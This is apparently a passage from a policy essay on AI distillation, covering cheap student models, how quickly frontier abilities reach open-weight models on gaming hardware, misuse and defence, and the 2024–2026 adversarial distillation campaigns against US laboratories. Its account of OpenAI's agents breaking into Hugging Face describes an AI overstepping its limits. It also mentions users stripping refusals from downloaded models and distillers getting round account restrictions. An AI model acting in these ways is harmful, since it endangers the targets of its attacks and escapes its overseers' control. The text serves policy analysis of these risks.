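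For an open-weight student, a passed test also applies only to the version the developer released, because users can retrain it later. DeepSeek warns that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's protections. Tests on release would still catch safeguards that a developer damaged by accident, as seems to have happened to Llama's. The duty to test could apply only to students that reach a set level of dangerous ability, so that the maker of a letter-sorting model is spared the expense.

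## The laboratories' own small models: cheaper copies mean more copies

An exemption would mostly protect the routine practice of a company distilling its own large model into a cheaper one and selling both. The company takes nothing from a competitor, and because the smaller model runs on the company's own servers, the same filters and account rules can apply to it. This doesn't make the most capable models any more capable. But customers and the company itself can afford many more attempts at a task with the smaller model, and for some kinds of work ten of its attempts are worth more than one by the larger model.

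### Gemini Flash and its teachers

Major AI companies routinely distil their most advanced models into lighter ones, as Helen Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She names Gemini Flash, Google's fast and cheap line of models, and cites the Latent Space podcast episode *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, in which Jeff Dean discussed it. Dean is Google's chief AI scientist and one of the three researchers who named distillation in 2015.

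Dean said Google can distil Flash from its larger Pro models or from internal models it may not intend to release, so the public may get a distilled copy of a model that is never released. Google owns both models, so the student can learn from the teacher's output probabilities, as DistilBERT did. According to Dean, these probabilities make it worthwhile to train a small model on the same data many times.

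Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025 at about a quarter of Gemini 3 Pro's price per token. Dean says distillation gets "very close" to the largest model's performance, but he doesn't quantify what a student loses. He also told Latent Space that for several generations the new Flash has been as good as the previous Pro, or substantially better. An ability first sold at the Pro price is therefore available at the Flash price one generation later.

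Dean doesn't see small models as an alternative to frontier models, because Google needs the frontier model to make a good small one. This complicates the case for the exemption, because income from cheap copies helps pay for the next large model, and a company that couldn't distil would have less reason to build a teacher model too expensive to offer to most customers.

Distillation is only one reason AI is getting cheaper. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold per year since 2023. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which matched benchmark scores with old price lists from the Internet Archive, also found an exponential decline. Over roughly the same period, chips' performance per dollar rose about 49% a year, according to Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman's estimate. The remaining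 fall, almost ninefold a year (13 divided by 1.49), comes from everything else, including distillation, better training methods, more efficient software and small models trained on unusually large amounts of text.

### Ten attempts for the price of one

Suppose a teacher solves 50% of tasks on one attempt. Its student costs a tenth as much per attempt and solves 20%. By the usual measure the student is much worse, but the price of one teacher attempt buys ten student attempts, and the pass@k formula gives the chance that at least one of them is right:

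1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 89%.

More generally, if r student attempts cost as much as one teacher attempt, the student is the better buy whenever

p_S > 1 − (1 − p_T)^(1/r),

where p_S and p_T are the two models' chances of success on one attempt. With p_T at 50% and r at 10, the threshold is 6.7%. A student that succeeded only one time in fourteen would still come out ahead.

In the best-known experiment on this, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave an open-weight model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, up to 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one. Those scores are long out of date, but they showed that a weaker model could overtake a stronger one just by making more attempts.

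The 89% in the example depends on the attempts being independent and the student having the same 20% chance of success on every task. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and students with very different success rates on individual tasks can have the same average.

| Where the student's 20% comes from | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A 20% chance on every task | 20% | 89% |
| A 40% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 50% |
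| Certain success on a fifth of the tasks, none on the rest | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, the student only matches the teacher's single attempt. In the last row, nine of the ten attempts waste money.

Actual models fall between these extremes. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fixed 15.9% of bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250, but it would have fixed practically all of them in 250 attempts if its chance on every bug had been 15.9%. Alibaba's 8B Qwen3 student scored 55% on AIME after its first phase of training, yet failed three of the 30 problems in all 64 attempts. It would have solved every problem within those attempts if all had been equally hard for it.

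Models also stop improving at some point when they use the extra computation for longer reasoning instead of fresh attempts. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared benchmark scores with the number of tokens models used. Scores levelled off past a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, about 14 times the 111,000 needed by one trained with 10^25 (the article's summary gives 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times). A student model that needed 14 times as many tokens would cost more overall, even at a tenth of the price per token.

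The exchange rate depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla also compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained about five times as much from each additional token. On tau2-bench, where agents deal with simulated customers, the smaller one gained more. The larger model's advantage was mostly on harder benchmarks, so small copies can probably best replace their teachers on work that is already fairly easy.

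### Finding the right answer among ten

Like any pass@k score, the 89% is useful only if someone can pick out the right answer. Without a check, a user who picks one of the student's ten answers at random is right 20% of the time, even though generating all ten costs as much as one attempt by the teacher.

An imperfect check gives a result in between. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 10% of the wrong ones, and the user picks at random among the answers it accepts. On average each attempt produces an accepted right answer 20% of the time and an accepted wrong one 8% of the time. The user then ends up with a right answer in

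(0.20 / 0.28) × (1 − 0.72^10) ≈ 69%

of cases. More attempts can raise this to 71% at most, because the wrong answers that slip through accumulate as fast as the right ones. Taking the most common answer can help if the student's mistakes are scattered, but a student that keeps making the same mistake will outvote its own correct answers. Brown and colleagues found that voting, and scoring the answers with a second model, stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

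Checking an answer may also cost more than producing it. Suppose a teacher attempt costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5, a student attempt costs 0.1 and succeeds with probability 0.2, and each check costs c. If the user keeps trying until an answer passes a perfect check, the average cost of a success is (1 + c)/0.5 with the teacher and (0.1 + c)/0.2 with the student. The student is four times cheaper when checking is free, but the teacher is cheaper when c is above 0.5. Cheap copies are therefore most useful when checking is automated, and add little when an expert has to read every answer.

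Small models are commonly used in speculative decoding, where a small draft model proposes the next several tokens and the large model verifies them all in one step. This is faster than having the large model write them one at a time. A good draft model predicts what the large model would have written, which is what compression distillation trains a student to do. Speculative decoding doesn't make the large model more capable, but it lets the same chips produce about 1.6 to 2 times as much text in total, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

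### From cheap attempts to training data

A laboratory can also train its next model on the attempts that pass a check. Suppose it has 1,000 problems whose answers a program can check. For the price of one teacher attempt at each, it gets correct solutions to about 500 problems from the teacher or, under the favourable assumptions above, about 890 from the student. The student's set includes solutions to problems the teacher failed. If a model trained on that set learns to solve such problems on the first attempt, it may be better than the teacher.

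A laboratory could repeat the process, using each new model to produce better solutions than it can write on a first attempt and then training a successor on them. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, and Ruiloba Portilla notes that it resembles the way DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go. Ruiloba Portilla also estimates that the cost of running one standard set of benchmarks has fallen by a median factor of 73 per year, though the estimate varies greatly with the level of performance. As that cost falls, generating reasoning traces for training also becomes cheaper. The public data don't show whether any laboratory is running the full loop.

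This is the most serious problem for the exemption in the routine case. Each step could qualify as distillation, and the first, making the small copy, could meet every condition of the exemption. The gain in ability comes from making many attempts and checking them. The gain is limited because a student model that never solves the hardest problems produces no training data about them.

### More agents on the same chips

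Models that need less computation let a fixed stock of chips run more copies, just as they let a fixed budget pay for more. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could work at once on the chips that manufacturers can produce from 2025 through 2027, given the supply of high-speed memory.

| Model that the agents run on | Equivalent in full-time workers' hours |
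|---|---|
| Today's most capable models | 140 to 700 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model | 8 billion |

The second row corresponds to 1.9 billion agents running day and night. Changing the model multiplies the hours by 11 to 57 without adding chips. DeepSeek V4 Pro isn't a compressed copy of the models in the first row, so the comparison illustrates the effect of using a model that needs less compute but doesn't measure the effect of distillation. Li and Bye also count only hours, and an hour of a weaker model's work may be worth much less.

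Hardware is improving at the same time. In November 2026, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing power. The estimate covers only hardware, not savings from models that need less computing. It combines chip sales with an index that rates chips on their memory and their communication with one another as well as their arithmetic speed, as Li (2026) describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. If developers also halved the capacity that each agent needs, there would be room for 9.2 times as many agents as a year earlier.

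Dean expects cheap copies to lead to more work, rather than the same tasks done for less money, because people ask for more as models improve. He now gives models much more complicated coding tasks than he did a year ago. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, handled 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026, according to its *State of AI, 2026* (2026). Agents' share of those tokens rose from 19% to 79%. Lower prices explain only part of the increase, because a growing marketplace also attracts new customers and agents became more capable during the year.

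### Whether more agents speed up AI research

One worry is that cheap student models will speed up frontier development. The usual reply is that a shortage of experiments and good judgment limits the research, and that more agents alone won't fix that shortage.

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 40 go to writing code and analysing results and 60 to waiting for experiments to run. If ten times as many agents could divide the work perfectly, the 40 days would shrink to 4. The project would still take 64 days, making it only 1.56 times as fast, and even unlimited agents couldn't get it below 60. Experiments seem to take up a large part of a laboratory's resources. Media reports summarised in *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* indicate that most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 was used for something other than serving models or training runs. Research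 experiments probably account for that use.

This reply is right about the extra agents but leaves out the chips that smaller agents free for experiments. Suppose a laboratory uses 30% of its chips to run research agents and 70% for experiments. If students can do the same work with a tenth of the chips, they need only 3%, leaving 97% for experiments, about 39% more than before. If the experiments speed up in proportion, the 60 days of waiting fall to about 43. The laboratory therefore gains even when experiments are the bottleneck, provided the students are good enough to replace their teacher.

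The point about judgment is stronger. Ten cheap agents can propose ten research directions, but running the experiment may be the only sure way to test a proposal, and that can cost far more than asking the teacher for a better idea. When it does, c is well over 0.5 and the teacher is worth its price. A fix for a training program that crashes is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the program runs.

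Laboratories apparently find enough work of the second kind. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This figure measures how much the agents do, not how much progress results, and Epoch AI doesn't break it down by model size.

A regulator who tested only the student would see none of this, since its scores are the same whether one copy is running or a million. Toner recommends that frontier companies share data on how they use AI internally and how far they have automated their own research, which would show whether a cheap copy answers customers' emails or writes code for its teacher's successor. A legislature could also exempt distillation without exempting what the student does afterwards. A distilled model that helps develop a stronger one is still an AI improving another AI,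 and a ban could apply to that work however the developer made the model.

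## Frontier ability on ordinary hardware: diffusion as a risk

A company that runs small models on its own servers can see what customers do with them and close accounts. Nobody can do either when a model is open-weight and fits on a gaming computer. Such models are the strongest case for the objection from diffusion, which is that once a laboratory has built a model with a dangerous ability, distillation brings that ability sooner to people who would misuse it.

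### Access and performance

Cheaper training has two effects, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate with a simple model:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on training, f_h converts that money into arithmetic operations, and f_a converts the operations into performance, p. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a.

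The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys higher performance, so the developers with the largest budgets move further ahead. Because the same improvements cause both effects, Pilz and colleagues expect the biggest spenders to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else to follow as costs fall. Followers close the gap completely only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending since then has barely improved them.

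Pilz and colleagues don't discuss distillation, but a small addition to their model shows where it belongs. Measure performance as the base-10 logarithm of the money spent, so that a leader who spends $1 billion reaches 9 and a follower who spends $100 million reaches 8. Suppose that copying the leader's model makes the follower's money go five times as far, but can't lift the student above its teacher. The follower then reaches

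min(9, log₁₀(5 × 100,000,000)) = 8.7.

The leader stays at 9 because it has no better model to copy. Distillation therefore contributes mainly to the access effect. It can still help the leader indirectly, for instance by providing cheap student models for research work, as in laboratories that use their own small models.

Pilz and colleagues first assume in their model that everyone trains their own AI. They later drop this assumption and point out that a developer who publishes an AI model's parameters spares everyone else the cost of training it. Others then need only a computer that can run it, so a student's size matters more to its users than its training cost.

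### How long the frontier takes to reach a gaming computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated this delay for a single high-end gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500. It first calculated how large a model the card could hold. The card has 29.8 GiB of memory (1 GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes). Keeping track of an 8,000-token text takes about 6.6 GiB and other software takes about 2 GiB, which leaves about 21 GiB for the model's parameters. In a common compressed format each parameter takes 0.54 bytes, so the card has room for about 40 billion parameters.

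Epoch AI then collected the best open-weight models that fit on this card or its predecessor. It drew one trend line through these models' record scores over time and another through the record scores of all models, then averaged the time lag between the lines. For example, if the line for all models passes 60% in January and the line for the smaller models passes it in August, the lag at that score is seven months.

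| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combined score) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The data include several of DeepSeek's students. One, an 8-billion-parameter model made in May 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about level with the 60% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the previous October. Its compressed parameters would take up less than 5 gigabytes, so it doesn't even need a large gaming card.

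The real lags are probably a little longer than these. Epoch AI thinks the practical lag may be somewhat longer because small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks. Long reasoning also takes memory. Some reasoning models write 20,000 tokens on average, and keeping track of that many takes about 15 GiB instead of 6.6 GiB. By the same arithmetic, the card then has room for only about 25 billion parameters, too few for DeepSeek's 32B student.

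This is still the latest estimate for gaming cards in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its research on the subject. The newer figures cover open-weight models of any size, the best of which are far too large for one card. Epoch AI estimates that these best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months from January to May 2026.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability, which matters more for misuse than a general score. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. In October, a test by Epoch AI put the lag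 at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

The step from a large open-weight model to a small one takes longer. Ahmad Osman predicted in a talk, summarised by AI Engineer (2026), that a single RTX 5090 gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rates GLM-5.2 as similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. If Osman is right, the frontier ability of December 2025 will take about two years to reach a gaming card, twice the longest lag in the 2025 study. His forecast is one practitioner's guess, though he calls it conservative.

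### How much of this is distillation?

Epoch AI gives three reasons for the short lag before frontier ability reaches gaming cards: open-weight developers have scaled up their models about as fast as closed ones, distillation works, and graphics cards keep improving. It doesn't estimate how much each contributes.

Estimates of falling costs don't isolate distillation either. Epoch AI estimates from its capabilities index that the training compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold each year. If that continued, and chips kept doubling in performance per dollar about every two years, an ability that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $19,000 in four years. But Epoch attributes to better software every gain that extra compute doesn't explain. A student model's training compute normally excludes its teacher's, so gains from distillation would look like better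 algorithms. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of running a model at a given benchmark level falls five- to tenfold a year, and attributes this to economic forces, hardware and algorithms. A good distilled model could lower that price without anyone recording distillation as the cause.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to separate distillation from other ways that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete. These companies can invent better algorithms, but so can the leaders, who have more computers for experiments. They can also copy published or leaked methods, though the leaders can copy theirs too. Training on the leaders' outputs most clearly favours the followers, and the article tentatively estimates that it reduces the compute they need several-fold, but less than tenfold.

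The evidence for that guess is thin. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek's students matched models with several times their pre-training compute, and on a mathematics test they matched models with more than a hundred times as much, so the saving depends heavily on what the test measures. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation along with other methods, so sixfold is an upper limit for what distillation contributed. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may have several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, and people preferred the larger model's answers only about 56% of the time. But the smaller model does worse on some tests, especially tests of factual recall. According to the article, it would be surprising if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of abilities.

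If Busbridge and colleagues are right that a teacher doesn't change the minimum loss a model of a given size approaches, developers would have built some of these small models without distillation, but later and at a higher cost.

### Why misuse becomes harder to stop

When an ability exists only in models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can supervise everyone who has it. As the price falls, more people could misuse it, and some of them will want to. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus. However, DeepSeek's model got less far on average, and the simulated network had no staff defending it, so a real attack would be harder.

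Skill is the other barrier. When a software company publishes a security fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack anyone who hasn't installed the fix. Anthropic reports that this used to require scarce specialists, but its Mythos Preview model produced working attacks from 16 of the 39 fixes it tested, without human help. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported in June that even the slowest of the attacks on Windows took less than six hours. Less than five months later, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that people can use without an account with any provider, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

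In biology, an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical experience, as Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan emphasise in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A cheap model removes only part of the difficulty. But one successful biological attack could do far more damage than most computer attacks, and according to IFP, current models already outperform human virologists on questions about complex laboratory work.

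A downloaded student model comes without its provider's filters and monitoring, and users can remove its refusals. AISI points out that after release the developer can no longer improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the US comparison models.

Being unable to recall downloaded models matters more because a model can become more dangerous after its release, as people find better ways to use it. In *Import AI 468*, Clark describes how the startup Intology raised Claude Opus 5's score on a test of AI research from 34.1% to 44.7% by building better software around it. Better software could also make a model better at hacking. A company that discovers such a technique for a hosted model can add a safeguard, but nobody can add one to copies that people have already downloaded.

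### Using the delay to prepare

One reply to the objection is that the delay is useful. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, agrees that advanced AI could help terrorists or hackers cause a catastrophe, but argues that no government can keep a given level of ability from them indefinitely. As that ability gets cheaper, enforcement has to cover more people and computers, so it becomes more invasive and less effective. Toner would use the time before an ability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer, to build defences such as better security for power grids and other infrastructure, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiles of protective equipment.

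Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed level of ability. Bans on AIs improving AIs and limits on very large training runs are aimed at the frontier. Misuse, however, depends on whether a model has reached a fixed level of ability. A rule that covers only the largest training runs will cover the first model that can help a novice attack a power grid, but in a few years it will miss small models that can do the same. This supports defenders of the exemption, who would leave diffusion to a separate law, but only if someone passes that law.

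Whether the buffer is long enough depends on three lengths of time. Let F be how far ahead developers can foresee an ability, L the lag before it spreads, and D the time defenders need. If D is longer than F + L, people are exposed for

D − (F + L).

Suppose hospitals need 24 months to replace vulnerable systems, developers foresee the relevant hacking ability 6 months before the first model has it, and open-weight models have it 6 months after the first model does. Even if the hospitals start replacing their systems as soon as developers foresee the ability, they are exposed to attacks using open-weight models for a year.

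Refusing the exemption would lengthen L. If distillation makes an ability k times cheaper to reproduce, and all other progress makes it g times cheaper each year, followers without distillation would need an extra

log k / log g

years. Taking k as 3 to 5, which is one reading of Epoch AI's "several-fold", and g as 6, the extra delay is about 7 to 11 months. In the example, that would remove most of the hospitals' year of exposure. The inputs are rough, but the result suggests that the objection from diffusion is about a delay worth having.

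However, the calculation assumes that every developer obeys. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two leading open-weight models in AISI's 2026 comparison, come from Chinese companies, and a British or American ban on distillation wouldn't bind those companies. Such a ban would also stop companies from making small models that never leave their own servers. Toner supports more limited efforts to slow the spread of new abilities, such as the present practice of keeping frontier models private until open equivalents appear months or years later.

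Even a long buffer doesn't help defenders who can't act in time. According to Axios, most computer attacks exploit known flaws that have a fix the victims haven't installed. Installing a fix can require testing it first, to avoid crashes, and shutting systems down for a while. Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, that several threats may arrive at once, and that a new technique may suddenly make existing models better at hacking.

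Pilz and colleagues suggest that the leaders could use their stronger models to defend everyone else, for example by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This is promising for software but less so for biology, where even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. They think governments may have to restrict the spread of abilities that favour attackers this heavily.

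### What one more copy adds

Another reply is to judge each copy by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds given what people can already use. Thinking Machines, an AI startup, applied this test before releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. According to Clark, it retrained versions of both to comply with harmful requests, as a malicious user might, and tested them on dangerous biological and cyber tasks. Neither gave more help than existing open-weight models.

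Comparing a new model with those anyone can already download works well for most distilled copies, because a student that is worse at everything than an available model, and no easier to run, adds almost nothing. But the comparison gets weaker with repetition, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If a regulator allowed any model up to 5% more capable than the best one available, ten releases could each pass and together raise the level by 63%. A fixed limit on particular dangerous abilities would prevent this.

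The answer also depends on what counts as already available. A hosted teacher is available to the public, but only with its safeguards, so a downloadable student can add risk without adding ability. In another case, the student matches a large open-weight model that few people can run at home. Anyone can already rent a computer to run the large model, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's prices show how little that can cost. Running the student at home still removes the last company involved, the one renting out the computer. Pilz and colleagues want such companies to check who their customers are and to shut down harmful uses. For a small copy of an existing open-weight model, losing that oversight may add more to the marginal risk than the saving in money does.

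Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar comparison for hacking. Free automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale no person could match, and they ended up helping defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems. Because language models add to those tools, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the models call for extraordinary restrictions. Their argument is good for finding flaws but weaker for turning a published fix into an attack. Anthropic reports that until recently, the main obstacle to this was a shortage of specialists. Defenders gain nothing comparable from being able to attack a flaw they already know how to repair.

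### Building resilience

If copies will spread anyway, governments can make them less harmful. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue for reducing the harm from "a given level of diffusion", because controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as more developers appear and also blocks beneficial uses. The expected harm from misuse is roughly

number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × damage per success.

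Restrictions on models lower the number of attempts, while better defences lower the other two quantities and work whether the attacker uses a distilled model, a stolen one or none. But if cheap copies increase the number of attempts tenfold, defences must cut the product of the other two by 90% to keep the harm the same.

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in this kind of resilience. They regard strict control of access as brittle, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it, and as harmful to liberty, because enforcing it would mean licensing new models and restricting open-weight ones. They cite the internet as a precedent. When malicious programs began to spread through networks, society paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at installing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers. They acknowledge that this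 took time, and that for a while 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

The essay also explains why resilience may arrive late. It requires legislators, agencies, hospitals, schools and many others to act, and Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at coordinating such work. In November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they and Rishi Bommasani called resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If that is so, governments should spend more on it, but they can't yet rely on it to contain what an exemption would allow. The Knight Institute essay argues that restrictions gain only a few months, so a hospital whose defences have been neglected would have only those months to prepare.

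An incident in July 2026 showed that cheap open-weight models can also strengthen defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, considers this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a criminal gang can. Both can be right, since Hugging Face, unlike most hospitals, has engineers who can put a new model to work during an attack.

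### Spreading ability on purpose

Some people go further and want faster diffusion. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for slowing, or "pacing", automated AI research. Under IFP's proposal, the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to serving customers and building applications. One of IFP's criteria for any such policy is that it slow the spread of existing abilities as little as possible.

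This is probably the most favourable policy for an exemption, since providing cheap access to existing AI is one of the things it would have laboratories do instead of risky research. It would work best if providing access didn't also help that research, but students need less compute, which frees chips for research, so the policy would have to limit how those chips are used. IFP also opposes adversarial distillation and warns that in some fields diffusion may benefit attackers before defenders can prepare.

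The AI researcher Jeremy Howard values wide access for a different reason, which is to avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. His proposal on Willison's weblog would let everyone except the leading laboratory use the leading model for frontier research. The proposal is also meant to slow the frontier, though Howard himself opposes slowing AI down and would prefer to open it up as much as possible. The imbalance is a real concern, and IFP also lists concentrated power among the risks of automated research. Distilled copies only partly remedy it. If a company keeps its teacher for internal use and releases a weaker student, outsiders gain some ability, but the company stays ahead and can usually afford to run many more copies.

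Howard's argument is about access, which a company can also provide through its own servers while monitoring use. But a company that can cut off a dangerous user can also cut off a competitor or a critic. According to AISI, open-weight models also let users keep their data private, and no provider can change or withdraw the model they depend on.

Staged release would give users some of that independence while keeping the buffer. Thinking Machines is considering a sequence in which a developer first offers a new model only through its own service, then perhaps lets customers retrain it there, and finally publishes the parameters. A distilled student could go through the same stages while defenders prepare for what it can do. If no defence against an ability is likely to be ready in time, as with some biological abilities, the developer would have to keep it out of the student. Thinking Machines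 is also looking into removing dangerous knowledge from the original training data, which would have to be done for both the student's starting model and its teacher.

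## Distillation campaigns against US laboratories, 2024 to 2026

A developer can release a model in stages only if nobody copies it first. American laboratories and the US government say that, since 2024, several Chinese companies have copied Claude, GPT and other closed models by training their own models on the outputs without permission. These accusations of adversarial distillation have led to a White House memorandum, an advisory from three federal agencies and a bill in Congress.

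### From suspicion to a federal advisory

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it suspected the company of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their Nature paper that they had not trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained its base model on web pages, some of which may have contained text generated by other models.

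OpenAI renewed the accusation in February 2026. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the company told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

Anthropic published the first detailed figures that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them with high confidence to three companies.

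| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What the company wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of software tools |

The grading requests made Claude a judge for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, so a DeepSeek model could learn from Claude's scores without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that version within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

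On 23 April the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused entities based mainly in China, in a memorandum, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier systems. The office promised to share information with the American companies, help them coordinate their defences, and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

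In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but consistently beat the other models it tested. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. On 22 July the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to build K3. He didn't explain how the government reached that conclusion. Moonshot didn't answer a request for comment from Johnson (2026), who reported the accusation in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. By then Anthropic had also accused Alibaba of distilling its models through 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks, more than it had attributed to the other three companies combined.

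The broadest accusation came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory (2026) on distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They advised American companies to share what they knew and to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, which would make the data less useful for training.

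China's government responded the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's AI to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and threatened countermeasures. But it also called distillation a common practice that American companies use too, and accused Washington of a double standard, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times.

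Elon Musk gave that last charge some support in 2026, when he acknowledged in court that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models and said that AI companies generally distil one another.

The United States had not acted on its threats by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to the foreign firms on it.

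### How much did the copying contribute?

In February Anthropic wrote that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. By September the agencies were calling distillation the core of the companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, similarly argues that well-funded companies in a cutthroat market would be making a remarkable strategic error if they ran such campaigns without getting a return. It adds that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is relatively undeveloped, so Chinese AI companies may depend on distillation to get such data. This is good evidence that the data were worth having, but it doesn't show how much better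 the models became.

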